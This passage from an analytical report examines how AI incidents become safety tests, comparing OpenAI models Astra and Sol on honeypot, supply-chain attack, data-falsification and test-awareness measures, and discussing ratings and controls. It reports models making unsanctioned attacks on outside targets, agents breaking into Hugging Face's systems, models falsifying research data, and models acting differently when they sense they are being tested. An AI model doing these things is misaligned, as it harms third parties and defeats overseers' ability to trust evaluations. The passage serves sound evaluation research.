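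In the version described in the card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to two of 500. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a controlled experiment, because only the instructions changed. The result supports one of AISI's explanations for July, that the missing instruction mattered, and suggests that explicitly ruling out internet access is an easy precaution for anyone running such tests.

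On 28 September AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is well above the card's 12%, perhaps because AISI used different scenarios or counted attacks differently, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than either rate alone.

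That comparison reverses the result of OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Sol attacked in more than half of runs and Astra never did. Both tests came out of incidents in the same summer, and both put an agent in front of a hacking task it couldn't solve. There are several possible explanations:

- Astra's training may have taught it to leave test infrastructure alone without teaching it the same restraint towards strangers on the internet.
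- A supply-chain attack takes skill to complete. Sol may have tried nearly as often and failed, in which case the higher figure partly measures capability.
- Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only when it was sure that nobody could be hurt, the result would say much less about real use. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

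The last explanation offers limited comfort. Models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

A developer that had relied on either test alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer in general. One incident can be turned into several reasonable tests, and which model looks safer can depend on the test chosen.

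### Whether incidents have moved a rating

OpenAI classed Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. It based the decision on benchmarks and expert-supervised tests (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser component. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 that had become public more recently, and it found and used two previously unknown ones as well. Astra then broke into a well-protected browser and an operating system without expert guidance. The browser took 29 hours, plus another 12 after the experts noticed that the first version lacked some of its normal protections.

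In the same document, OpenAI cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger safeguards and as the source of the honeypot test, but not as evidence for the rating. It points out that Astra took no part in the break-in. The two models that did take part broke into a real company's systems, and OpenAI had still not rated either of them Critical.

This is defensible, because the threshold requires a model to develop attacks on many well-protected systems, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them, and one intrusion by a large group of agents may not meet it. Even for Astra the evidence was somewhat mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

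Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the same change to the recent incident disclosures. It is fairly safe to infer that this reason also applies to Opus 5.5.

Anthropic therefore changed its rating because of incidents that had not first been turned into tests, while OpenAI changed its rating because of tests that did not come from incidents. Neither company has described a case in which an incident led to a test and the result changed a rating. One reason may be that the new tests mostly measure propensity, while OpenAI's formal thresholds are about capability. For example, Astra's clean honeypot score supported the case that its safeguards were good enough for release, but had no bearing on whether Astra was Critical.

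### How far to trust the comparisons

None of these studies had a control for the effect of learning from an incident. Astra differs from Sol in its training data, its abilities and the way OpenAI graded it during training, so it might have left the honeypot alone even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face. Training a second copy of Astra without the lessons of the summer would provide a proper control, but it would be extremely expensive.

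A method that takes less work is to withhold some of the incidents from the engineers who train the next model. Suppose the invented coding company has 20 tests based on users' reports. It gives the engineers ten, chosen at random, and withholds the other ten. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 5% on the shared tests but only from 40% to 30% on the withheld ones, most of the improvement is specific to the cases the engineers saw. If both rates fall to 5%, the improvement probably extends beyond those cases.

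OpenAI already does something similar in places. It wrote the auto-review and barrier tests after training ended, and half the prompts in its jailbreak tests come from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Astra did well on these tests, and simple memorisation is unlikely to explain why. But engineers working on the next model will know about the tests, so a developer will need new variants for each release.

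Test results can be distorted if a model recognises that it is being tested, even if it never trained on the test. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the sessions in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the comparison can only account for awareness that the models write down.

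Developers also choose which incidents to turn into tests and which results to publish. Outside evaluators are the best available check on this. AISI's simulation, for example, produced the least flattering result for Astra of any test here, and OpenAI published an early version of it in its own card. But outside evaluators often get little time with a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. It found that the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

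Outsiders can run some production-based tests without a developer's help. OpenAI repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tests based on incidents are harder for outsiders to build because they require detailed knowledge of what happened. AISI had full records of its July runs because the incident had happened on its own machines. For an incident inside a company, an outside evaluator has only what the developer chooses to share.
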